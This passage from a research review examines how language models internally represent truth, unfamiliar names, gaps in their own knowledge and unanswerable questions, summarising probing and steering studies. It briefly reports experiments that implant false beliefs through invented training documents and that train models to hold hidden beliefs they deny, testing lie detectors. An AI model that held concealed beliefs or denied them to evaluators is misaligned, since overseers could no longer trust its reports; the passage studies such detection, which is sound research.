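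Training on new text can change the probes' scores much more. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments that implant false facts in a model, either by training it on invented documents or through its prompt. With both methods, truth probes then scored multiple-choice answers in line with the false fact. Warning the model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened the effect of the prompt more than the effect of the documents.

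*Social Priors* (2026) gives a cleaner example. It finds one truth direction in Qwen3-32B, using only statements about cities and Spanish words, and applies it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. Many of these had learned one of four conflicting accounts of the world. The direction still separated ordinary true and false statements, with a median AUROC of 0.96. On the disputed claims, it gave higher scores to the account each version had learned. Negating the claims reversed the scores in all 12 cases where this could be tested.

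The direction therefore follows what a model has learned to treat as true, even when that is false. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reaches a similar view by probing models' own answers. The probe's reading can differ from whether an answer is correct, yet it predicts whether the model will take the answer back. This is useful for studying ignorance, since the aim is to learn about the model. But the model learned what to treat as true from text, most of it written by people. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, and raises the question of how they would behave in a system that knew more than people do. None of these experiments tests such a system.

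The probes may also not be robust. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies them to altered versions of the same statements and concludes that what they detect relies on superficial resemblance. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that they deny, and found that every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann reached much the same conclusion three years earlier.

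### A third signal

A probe with only two labels still has to give "Euclid was born on 3 March" a score. A score near the middle could mean that the model has no evidence either way, or just that the probe works badly on such sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) therefore adds a third label, "neither". It defines a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives the statement a probability above some threshold, false if it gives the negation a probability above that threshold, and neither if both fall short. The lake's depth and Euclid's birthday would both count as neither, so even a perfect probe of this sort would not separate what the model itself does not know from what nobody knows.

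Their probe, sAwMIL, differs from earlier ones in where it looks as well as in its labels. Most truth probes use the last token of a statement. sAwMIL takes the hidden states of all the tokens and learns which of them matter:

1. It treats each statement as a bag of hidden states. For each label, a linear classifier learns to separate bags with that label from all the others, on the assumption that only a few states in a bag carry the signal.
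2. It keeps the highest-scoring states as positive examples, provided that they come from the part of the statement that settles its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia".
3. It trains a new linear classifier on these individual states. The result is one direction each for true, false and neither.
4. It combines the three scores into probabilities, and uses a separate set of labelled statements to work out which labels it can rule out. The labels that remain include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. If more than one label remains, or none, the probe abstains.

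The tests covered 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models or close to it, and the rest were trained for chat. Each of the three datasets contains statements that are true, false or neither, in plain and negated form.

| Dataset | Statements | True or false example, paraphrased | Neither example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 7,252 | Mâcon is in France | Staakess is in Marbate |
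| Medical indications | 6,903 | Zolpidem treats angina | Alostat treats candigemia |
| Word definitions | 8,500 | A corsage is a nosegay | A kharter is not a greging |

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted abstentions by three two-label probes as "neither", but these probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities and drugs as true or false. Probes trained on all three labels did much better, and sAwMIL generalized best across datasets. Asking the models directly worked less well because they tended to overuse one answer, as Qwen2.5-14B did with "false".

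The directions sAwMIL found for true and false were not exact opposites either. They scored 1.93 on a measure of how many dimensions two directions span, which ranges from 1, when both lie on a single line, to 2. The models therefore do not seem to store falsehood simply as the absence of truth, so they could also have a separate signal for having no evidence either way.

The paper tested whether the models use the truth direction by steering with it just before the word that completes a statement, then comparing the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. sAwMIL's direction had a specific effect of 0.44 in standardised units, against 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction. The paper reports no matching test for the "neither" direction, so this third signal can be decoded, but the paper gives no evidence that it affects what the models write.

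### What the "neither" statements test

The names in the "neither" statements come from a program that learns which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names and generates new ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated 500 city names, removed those they found in a geographical database or a web search, and kept 219. They paired these at random with invented countries, and invented the drug names, disease names and nouns in a similar way.

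Staakess does not exist, so these statements, like the question about the invented Belgian botanist, test neither a model's own gaps nor collective ignorance. They were meant to imitate a model's own gaps without requiring knowledge of its training data, and the paper calls for further checks on whether the imitation works. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper that uses such statements, describes them more cautiously as deliberately unfamiliar claims.

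Elsewhere in the data, some statements labeled true or false may concern facts the model does not know. Half of the cities are a random selection from the less populous places on the list, and a small model may know nothing about some of them. A probe that correctly detected this would answer "neither" and be marked wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise the same problem with Bissau, a real city whose location anyone can check on a map but a model may never have learned.

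The most likely alternative explanation for the third signal is that the names are unfamiliar. A model can detect that "Staakess" is unfamiliar before it processes anything about a location. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar names is sharper in the medical dataset, because its real drugs and diseases all had to appear in widely used collections of text.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that familiarity matters. Dies and colleagues added statements from fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home, is a city in the Pacific Ocean. Like the statements about invented cities, these count as neither true nor false of the real world, but their subjects probably appeared in the models' training data. The researchers then retrained the probe with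 one group or the other relabelled as true, and counted how many actually true statements it stopped classifying as true. They also ran a version in which prompts presented the chosen statements as true.

Across 21 models, the unfamiliar statements generally disrupted the models' truth judgments more than the fictional ones did, especially with prompts, where the models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. "Neither" is therefore not a uniform category for these models. But both groups are about things that do not exist. "Euclid was born on 3 March" has a familiar name, an ordinary date and a definite truth value, so a probe that had learned to detect strange names would find none in it.

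## How a model registers gaps in its own knowledge

Unfamiliar names make truth probes hard to interpret, but they also help show what a model has not learned. A model that does not recognise a basketball player's name has probably not learned where the player was born. If its hidden states encode that the name is unfamiliar, they contain evidence of a gap in the model's own knowledge before it has recalled any particular fact.

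### Recognising a name

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open-weight models from Google, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences stating facts about each one.
2. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between.
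3. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and used a sparse autoencoder to split it into latents.
4. For every latent, they worked out how often it was active on unknown entities and how often on known ones. The difference is the latent's separation score: s = f(unknown) − f(known), or the reverse for a latent that marks known entities.
5. They took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. Latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens did not qualify.

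Suppose a latent is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, so its score for players is 0.85. If it scores about as well on films and cities but only 0.40 on songs, its overall score is 0.40, the lowest of the four. A latent that works for only one type of entity therefore can't rank first.

The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The highest-scoring "known" latent was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the highest-scoring "unknown" latent was active on the altered names Michael Joordan, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

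Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are rough. A model can guess a fact about an entity it has never encountered, or know an entity well but fail to recall the tested facts. The examples also don't show whether the second latent detects missing knowledge or just garbled names. To check, the researchers used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown latents were active more often on these titles, and the known latents less often. The songs are real and people know who recorded them, so they are good examples of a model's own gaps, although some titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

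### From recognition to refusal

Google's researchers had trained these autoencoders on the base model, and Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents in the chat version with 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified 2B chat model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown latent's direction made it refuse almost all of them, while editing the weights so that no layer could write along that direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known latent's direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama.

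Since the base model already had this latent, refusal training more likely taught the chat model to refuse when the latent is active.

The known and unknown latents also affect recall. When Gemma completes a fact about an entity, early attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) gather the name into its last token. Later heads carry facts from that token to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown latent's direction at the name reduced this attention, even for known names, while adding the known latent's direction increased it. This suggests that the directions do more than trigger phrases like "Unfortunately, I don't have access".

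Refusals in other models may have little to do with failed recall. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, 153 of them about obscure facts from before its training cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model seems to have learned to refuse when a date looks recent, which is a poor guide to most of the gaps in its knowledge.

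Kazei also found that pushing this model's hidden states along a refusal direction turned only about one reply in three into a full refusal, no more than forcing the reply to start with the first words of a refusal did. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and did not change correct answers. Unlike the latent in Gemma, the direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins rather than what the model can recall.

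*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that produces a refusal by default. Features (interpretable components of a model's internal activity, much like latents) that respond to known entities suppress this refusal, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, so the model responds that it can't answer.

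The circuit can misfire, and Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cites these misfires as a source of hallucinations. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model never learned the fact in question, and the model can then make up an answer.

### Familiar names and reliable answers

Brzezinka measured how far familiarity and reliability diverge in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 plausible inventions. The prompts asked who or what each name referred to and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka took the readings at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the name, to reduce the influence of odd spellings.

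A linear probe was one way of reading the signal. Another needed no labels and measured how concentrated a layer's activity is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the feed-forward step, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ² and concentration = Σᵢ pᵢ²

With four neurons, the result is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if all four contribute equally. The idea was that recall might involve a small group of neurons, while invention spreads activity more widely. The table gives the AUROCs for athletes across the four models, and the middle column shows the better score from this measure and a related entropy. These scores count a difference in either direction.

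| What the signal had to separate | Concentration or entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented names | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure names | 0.97–1.00 | 0.998–1.00 |
| Obscure and invented names | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Right and wrong answers about famous athletes | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.93 |

The scores for both methods come from the best layer only. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole search, one run in twenty still reached about 0.70 to 0.74, so only scores well above that range are good evidence of more than chance.

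Strange spelling cannot explain the result in the second row, because all the names there are real. In the third row, the models represent obscure and invented athletes much more similarly, though the probe can still partly separate them. Some of the remaining difference may come from the form of the invented names. Brzezinka concludes that the signal reflects whether a name is familiar to the model, not whether the person exists.

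The last row covers comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, and its results are inconsistent. In one case the probe did worse than one trained on shuffled labels. Even the highest score, 0.93 for the largest model, comes from only nine athletes with unreliable answers and 33 with reliable ones. The models recognised Lewandowski but still added a world title that Lewandowski never won. All four models distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly, but under the strictest grading the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest about 19.

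The signal also had almost no effect on whether the Bielik models answered. In 2,520 replies about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedge. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts five times each, refused every time for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the two model families to reply.

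### Predicting success from the question

A familiar name is not enough if the question asks for a detail that the model never learned. A more useful signal would predict whether the model can answer the particular question. Kadavath and colleagues proposed two such estimates in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*:

- **P(True)** is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being correct. It requires an answer first, and then another pass through the model to score that answer, as *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) points out.
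- **P(IK)**, short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model knows the answer, given only the question.

Brzezinka summarises their result this way: models can largely predict whether they know an answer. P(IK) has since also become a baseline in work on unanswerable questions.

Kadavath and colleagues used proprietary models and released no code, so Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a similar idea on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, then let the model answer. The difference between the mean hidden states for questions it got right and questions it got wrong gave them a direction. They computed this direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other datasets.

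One comparison was with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100. The other was with an "assessor", a classifier that predicts the model's success from another system's numerical summary of the question and never sees the model's hidden states. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

| Questions | Hidden-state direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
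| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The direction worked well on new kinds of factual question but failed completely on word problems. On TriviaQA, the assessor did better than the direction in the other five models. A classifier that sees only the question can therefore predict many of a model's gaps if it trains on similar questions. The hidden states were more useful when the subject changed, because the assessor's cues mostly did not carry over.

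Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. Those questions had the lowest scores on the direction, lower than questions that the models tried and got wrong. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when finding the direction, which would explain low scores but not why they were lower than those for other wrong answers. The direction may partly measure how famous the subject of a question is. In Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's, and the wrong answers with high scores included a birth year for A. A. Milne that was off by ten years.

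Even a perfect estimate of success would not separate the two kinds of ignorance, because it would be close to zero for both the Finnish lake and Euclid's birthday.

### One signal or several

The failure on word problems suggests that a model may have more than one signal of likely error. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes at every layer of several models, including base models, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They used 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, maths and code.

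Most of the resulting directions in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly at right angles to one another. In Llama and in Mistral 7B, a probe that worked on its own dataset usually did no better than about chance on others. The main exceptions were datasets on related subjects. In Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, probes trained on any of three sets of maths word problems helped predict errors on the other two.

The right angles are weak evidence of separate signals. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so two noisy estimates of the same direction can easily end up far apart. Each probe may also have learned quirks of its dataset, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect of directions from their smaller datasets. The transfer between maths datasets is more informative because it shows that some of these probes detect more than the quirks of one benchmark.

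If models have several signals of likely error, it is harder to find one that specifically represents that nobody knows the answer. Even if a probe for open scientific questions gave a different direction from a probe for forgotten trivia, that would not be enough to show that the model represents collective ignorance separately. Probes for trivia and arithmetic also give different directions, and people know the answers to both. A fair test would have to compare questions on the same subject and in the same form, some with known answers and some without.

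### How much hidden states add

A probe may also add little to what the model's output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this on cybersecurity questions in October 2026. They first trained a classifier to spot errors using the prompt, the answer, token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a score from the model's hidden states and measured how much the AUROC rose.

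When the models had to produce catalogue codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses, the AUROC rose by 0.002 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.004 in Llama 3.1 8B. There was little room for improvement on this task, because the code alone was enough to detect Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. The multiple-choice questions are therefore the better guide, and they showed a small but real gain of 0.029 in Qwen and 0.060 in Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the first classifier could also use the model's full response.

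Li and colleagues took hidden states from the answer, so their result does not directly apply to probes that see only the question. Kazei tested probes of that kind, and the results varied by model. On the 784 questions, a probe predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the best classifier using features of the prompt, a gain within the noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gain on two trivia datasets was 21 to 25 points, and most of it remained when the dataset changed. Kazei found no equivalent of Llama 3's refusal training in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, so that training may have strengthened the signal, though the comparison can't establish that.

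A model's stated confidence is often a much worse guide than its hidden states. In *Knowing Without Naming*, models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to come up with an answer, and the ratings predicted success no better than chance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model recovered well-calibrated confidence, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The model's stated probabilities distorted this signal.

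These findings fit together if a model's uncertainty affects its token probabilities and the consistency of its answers, but its statements about itself reflect that uncertainty poorly. A probe may then add little for a researcher who has the probabilities and can ask the same question many times, while someone who sees only one reply misses much of the evidence that the model is uncertain.

### Ignorance that models share

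*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* shows that asking many models and keeping the questions they all fail could be a very unreliable way to find questions that nobody can answer. Its test set has 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a question in Arabic, a question in English and the sentence that contains the answer. The researchers asked five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters about each fact eight times in each language. They labelled a fact "known" if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, "weak" if at least 25% were, and "unknown" otherwise.

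Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. To compare two models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. For known facts, it was only 0.16 to 0.61.

The first range is high mainly because each model misses so many facts. If two models each missed 85% of the facts, with no connection between their gaps, both would miss 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the facts and at least one would miss 98%, for an overlap of 0.74. By the same reasoning, their overlap on known facts would be 0.08. For unknown facts, the overlap that the study measured was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, compared with 5 to 12 times for known facts.

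Whatever the cause, all of these facts are in a public encyclopedia. Five models can fail on a question that an Arabic speaker with a web browser could answer in a minute. Shared failure among models therefore doesn't show that nobody knows the answer, and a benchmark that labelled questions unanswerable because leading models had failed on them would contain many mistakes.

Larger models closed few of the gaps. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters in the Gemma 4 family raised the share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5% to 12.9%, and more than 80% were still unknown. The models seem to lack the answers rather than have them and rarely give them. For 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, the correct answer did not appear in any of the eight attempts.

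Hidden states nevertheless revealed the gaps before the model wrote anything. Linear probes separated known from unknown facts with AUROCs of 0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 in Gemma 4 31B, the only three models tested this way. The comparison was made easier by excluding weak facts and any unknown fact that the model had got right even once. Question length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.58, and subject popularity alone at most 0.60. Neither control rules out that the probes learned which topics the models tend to miss, which is how the assessor did so well on TriviaQA.

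A model can express doubt about these gaps more often in one language than in another. Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it did not know in English. Judged by a count of refusals, the same model would seem much more cautious in Arabic than in English.

### Why familiarity cannot reveal that nobody knows

None of these experiments compares what a model doesn't know with what nobody knows. But the way the signals work suggests that a name can be familiar or unfamiliar to a model whether or not anyone knows the answer to a question about it.

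| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows | Who wrote *Don Quixote*? | How deep is a certain small Finnish lake? |
| Nobody knows | On which day of the year was Euclid born? | On which day of the year was a certain medieval stonemason born, whose name survives in one account book? |
| There is no answer | In which year did Einstein win an Olympic medal? | When was an invented Belgian botanist born? |

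A familiarity signal separates this table's columns but not its rows. It would group Euclid with *Don Quixote*, and it would treat the lake, the stonemason and the botanist much alike, as the Bielik models nearly did with obscure and invented athletes. Famous open problems in mathematics also belong in the left column, because thousands of texts mention them by name.

A circuit like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku could make matters worse, because Euclid's name would suppress the default refusal and the stonemason's would not. Unless something else in the model registers that Euclid's birthday is unknown, the model should be more likely to invent a birthday for him than for the stonemason.

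A model could do better by treating failed recall about a familiar name as a sign that no record exists. That would be right for Euclid's birthday but wrong for the number of children in Lewandowski's first school class, which may well be in an old register in Poland. Fame makes it more likely that someone has written a fact down, but many facts about famous people never reach a model's training text.

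One result hints at a link between a model's own errors and what people have yet to find out. Ferrando and colleagues also searched the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, for latents whose activity before an answer differed between correct and incorrect replies, excluding refusals. The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent was most active on passages about missing information: investigators had not established the cause of a fire, people had shot at each other for unknown reasons, and a card game was to be tested on platforms not yet announced.

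This could be a single signal for both kinds of ignorance, and it is the closest the work on models' own gaps comes to finding one. But the latent was also active on a report that did not disclose a man's condition, which the police described as stable. Somebody knew his condition, and the game's publisher may have known the platforms, so the latent may respond to information missing from the text, whether or not anyone has it.

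## How a model registers that nobody knows an answer

Ferrando and colleagues came across that latent while looking for signs of error. Researchers who directly study unanswerable questions collect examples, match them with ordinary questions, and look for what separates the two labeled groups in the model's hidden states. A probe built this way can only be as specific as the questions used to build it, and few of those resemble the one about Euclid's birthday.

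### What the benchmarks contain

Much of this work relies on two question sets from 2023. One is SelfAware, from Yin, Sun and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from the existing sets SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, choosing the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions.

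To see why the questions lack answers, Yin and colleagues sorted a random 100 of them by hand.

| Category | Share | Example, paraphrased | Collective ignorance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe? | Often |
| Imagination | 15% | What will be the fastest form of transport in 2050? | No, there is no fact yet |
| Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather explore space or the deep sea? | No, this is a matter of taste |
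| Too many variables | 10% | How long will $24 last at $3 or $5 a week? | No, the spending is unspecified |
| Philosophical | 23% | How could a god come from nothing? | Doubtful, there may be no correct answer |

About two thirds of the sample concerns taste, philosophy or the future. Only a quarter concerns unsettled science, and with 100 questions sorted, the true share could be from about 17% to 34%. Even these may not all be questions that nobody can answer, because scientists can disagree about a question that some of them have answered correctly. Other labels are debatable too. For instance, "eight weeks or just under five" is a good answer to the example question about how long the money will last.

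The other set, Known-Unknown Questions, is larger, but a smaller share of its questions, about one in eight, are unsolved problems. Amayuelas and colleagues gave each crowd worker a category with examples and asked them to write a question and explain why its answer is unknown. They matched these questions with 3,447 known questions from the same three sources as SelfAware.

For most models, the answerable questions in SelfAware must include many that the model itself can't answer. Yin and colleagues assumed that models would know the answers because Wikipedia contains them, but in a small sample GPT-4 answered only 43% correctly, and an early InstructGPT model only 11%. A signal that meant only "no answer available" would therefore be active on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

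### Answerability behind confident answers

The idea that a model may register a missing answer and still reply confidently goes back to Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question about it, and the passage did not always contain the answer. They measured how well the models declined the right questions with the F1 score:

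F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, and R is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. If a model abstains on half of the unanswerable questions and on nothing else, P is 1 and R is 0.5. Its F1 is then 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale that most of these studies use.

With an ordinary prompt, the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 scored 46, 14 and 7 on three sets of questions. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the scores rose to 92, 84 and 67. The hint contained no information about any particular passage, so the model must already have been able to distinguish many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones, and needed only a prompt that made abstaining an option.

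Slobodkin and colleagues then looked for the same information in the hidden states. They trained a linear probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer at the first token of the reply. The probe separated the two groups, and a probe trained on one dataset also worked on the others. Although the last layer is close to the output, its hidden states evidently reflect more than whether the model is about to decline. When the researchers plotted these states for Flan-UL2, those for unanswerable questions that the model had answered formed a separate group from those for answerable questions.

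The questions are poor examples of what nobody knows, because "unanswerable" here means only that the accompanying passage does not contain the answer. One question asks when the NBA, the American basketball league, introduced the three-point line, and its passage is about a soccer league that had one too. Any history of basketball gives the year, and a model may well have learned it.

### Directions that transfer between kinds of question

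Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, asked whether a signal learned from such passages extends to other unanswerable questions. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

1. At every layer, and at each of the fixed tokens between the user's question and the reply, they took the difference of means between unanswerable and answerable questions. This gave them many candidate directions.
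2. They added each candidate to the hidden states and measured how strongly it pushed the model towards the reply "unanswerable".
3. They kept the candidate with the strongest effect, which always came from a layer near the middle of the model.
4. They scored new questions by how far their hidden states extended along this direction, and set a threshold for calling a question unanswerable.

The measure in the second step was the average, over test questions, of

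log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the next token is "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". A p of 0.5 gives zero, and a p of 0.9 gives about 2.2.

The directions reached F1 scores of 76 to 96 on questions from the same source, and they transferred better than an ordinary probe. On a passage-based set that the probe had not been trained on, it detected about 30% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average, while the direction detected about 7% fewer.

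The more relevant test was SelfAware, whose questions come without passages. The directions scored only 46 to 57 with the original thresholds, but 71 to 79 with thresholds refitted to SelfAware. This suggests that removing the passage shifted the values for all the questions, but the directions still ranked many of them correctly. On CREPE, a set of questions with false premises, the directions scored only 59 to 62 with refitted thresholds.

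This result does not show that a single signal covers every kind of question without an answer, from a missing sentence to an unsolved problem. Most of SelfAware concerns taste, philosophy and the future, and the scores cover the whole set, so a direction could reach the high 70s while doing badly on unsettled science.

Lavi and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the reply, so they may have found a control for abstaining rather than a representation of missing answers. Such a control would explain why strong steering made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions but also on 95% of answerable ones, and why steering the other way cut those rates to 19% and 2%.

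In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Lim, Kim and colleagues compared such directions for three reasons for having no answer: a passage that lacks it, a maths problem that cannot be solved, and a false premise. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between the three directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so they overlap but are far from identical.

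They also found the single line that best fits all three directions. If the directions have equal length and every pair has cosine c, that line captures (1 + 2c)/3 of their total squared length. This share would be 33% for unrelated directions and 100% for identical ones. It was 55% to 67% in the three models, which suggests that the directions have a sizeable shared part as well as parts specific to each reason.

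The shared part does not seem to encode the reason for abstaining. Lim and colleagues steered models along it while asking who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, which the models would normally answer with Cleopatra. Llama instead replied that "there is no record" of such a person, although historians have one. Qwen objected to a false premise, and Gemma called it a trick question. None of the three training sets contained questions that nobody can answer, so a direction for collective ignorance might include this shared part, a distinct part, or both.

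### When recognition does not lead to abstention

A 2026 experiment on SelfAware compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies with a probe of its hidden states at the last token of each question. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions, reached 97.4% by layer 15 of 32, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

The model abstained on 641 of the answerable questions, or 27.4%, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. Some of these abstentions may have been appropriate because the model did not know the answer, and others may have been requests for context, since people wrote the SQuAD questions to go with a passage. Whether the model abstained had almost nothing to do with whether the question was answerable, even though the probe recovered that distinction well.

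It is harder to say what the probe detected. Llama probably lacked the answers to many of the answerable questions, given its size. If so, a signal that tracked only whether the model had an answer could not have produced 97.4%, and the probe must have used something that separates SelfAware's unanswerable questions from ordinary trivia, including trivia the model does not know. That could be a representation that nobody knows the answer, or it could be the questions' subject matter or wording, which later experiments measure directly.

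The unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those on which it abstained, although the two groups overlapped heavily. This suggests that subject matter plays a part. A question like whether one would rather explore space or the deep sea may very clearly have no correct answer and also be easy to chat about.

The size of the gap is uncertain too, because a model with 3 billion parameters judged whether each reply was an abstention, and people checked only 15 of its verdicts. A balanced discussion of whether we are alone in the universe may count as an answer or an abstention, depending on the judge. The experiment also covered only one model and did not intervene on its hidden states, so it cannot show why recognition failed to affect the replies.

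Based on the impossible maths and code questions described earlier, Du and Hu argue that the models register the impossibility but that this signal is poorly connected to what produces an objection. The signal's direction is almost at right angles to the one for refusing harmful requests. They therefore looked for a direction tied to objecting, by comparing impossible questions on which a model pointed out the problem with those it simply answered. The average cosine between this direction and the impossibility direction was 0.40, which suggests a partial connection.

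This second figure matters more. Pointing out that a cotangent is undefined is different from refusing a harmful request, so there was little reason to expect those two directions to coincide. A weak link between registering an impossibility and objecting to it would explain the failures better.

Steering experiments support the idea that a model's later layers can respond to the impossibility signal. When Du and Hu added the impossibility direction to Mistral 7B's hidden states on valid code questions, the model treated 2%, 2%, 13% and 35% of the questions as invalid at four increasing strengths. Adding random directions had almost no effect. Similar experiments worked less consistently in other models, and the effect was weaker on questions about passages. In normal use, the signal often seems too weak to change the reply.

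The signal exists before assistant training. In six base models, a probe for impossible maths questions had a mean AUROC of about 0.98. Its wide angle to the refusal direction was also present before this training, which changed the angle only slightly.

Lim and colleagues found cosines of 0.25 to 0.68 between abstention and safety refusal, higher than the average of 0.087 in Du and Hu's work. Much of the difference may come from Du and Hu's removal of the 100 dimensions along which answerable questions vary most before they compare directions. This step removes much of the variation in topic and format. Without it, their average rises to 0.240, with individual values from 0.057 to 0.781. The rest of the difference may come from the choice of questions.

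These experiments concern facts that people know, such as that the cotangent of −540° is undefined. It is reasonable to guess that a signal for "nobody knows this" is just as weakly connected to the reply, but Du and Hu did not test this.

Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models to express uncertainty on questions from their own set that have no known answer. The 13-billion-parameter chat model's F1 score rose from 55 to 79 on their test questions and from 47 to 74 on SelfAware. Base models improved after about 256 examples and chat models after about 512. A few hundred examples cannot teach a model everything that nobody knows, so the training must have taught it to use something it could already detect. That could have been a signal that the answer is unknown, or merely the style of such questions.

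### How often models abstain when the answer is unknown

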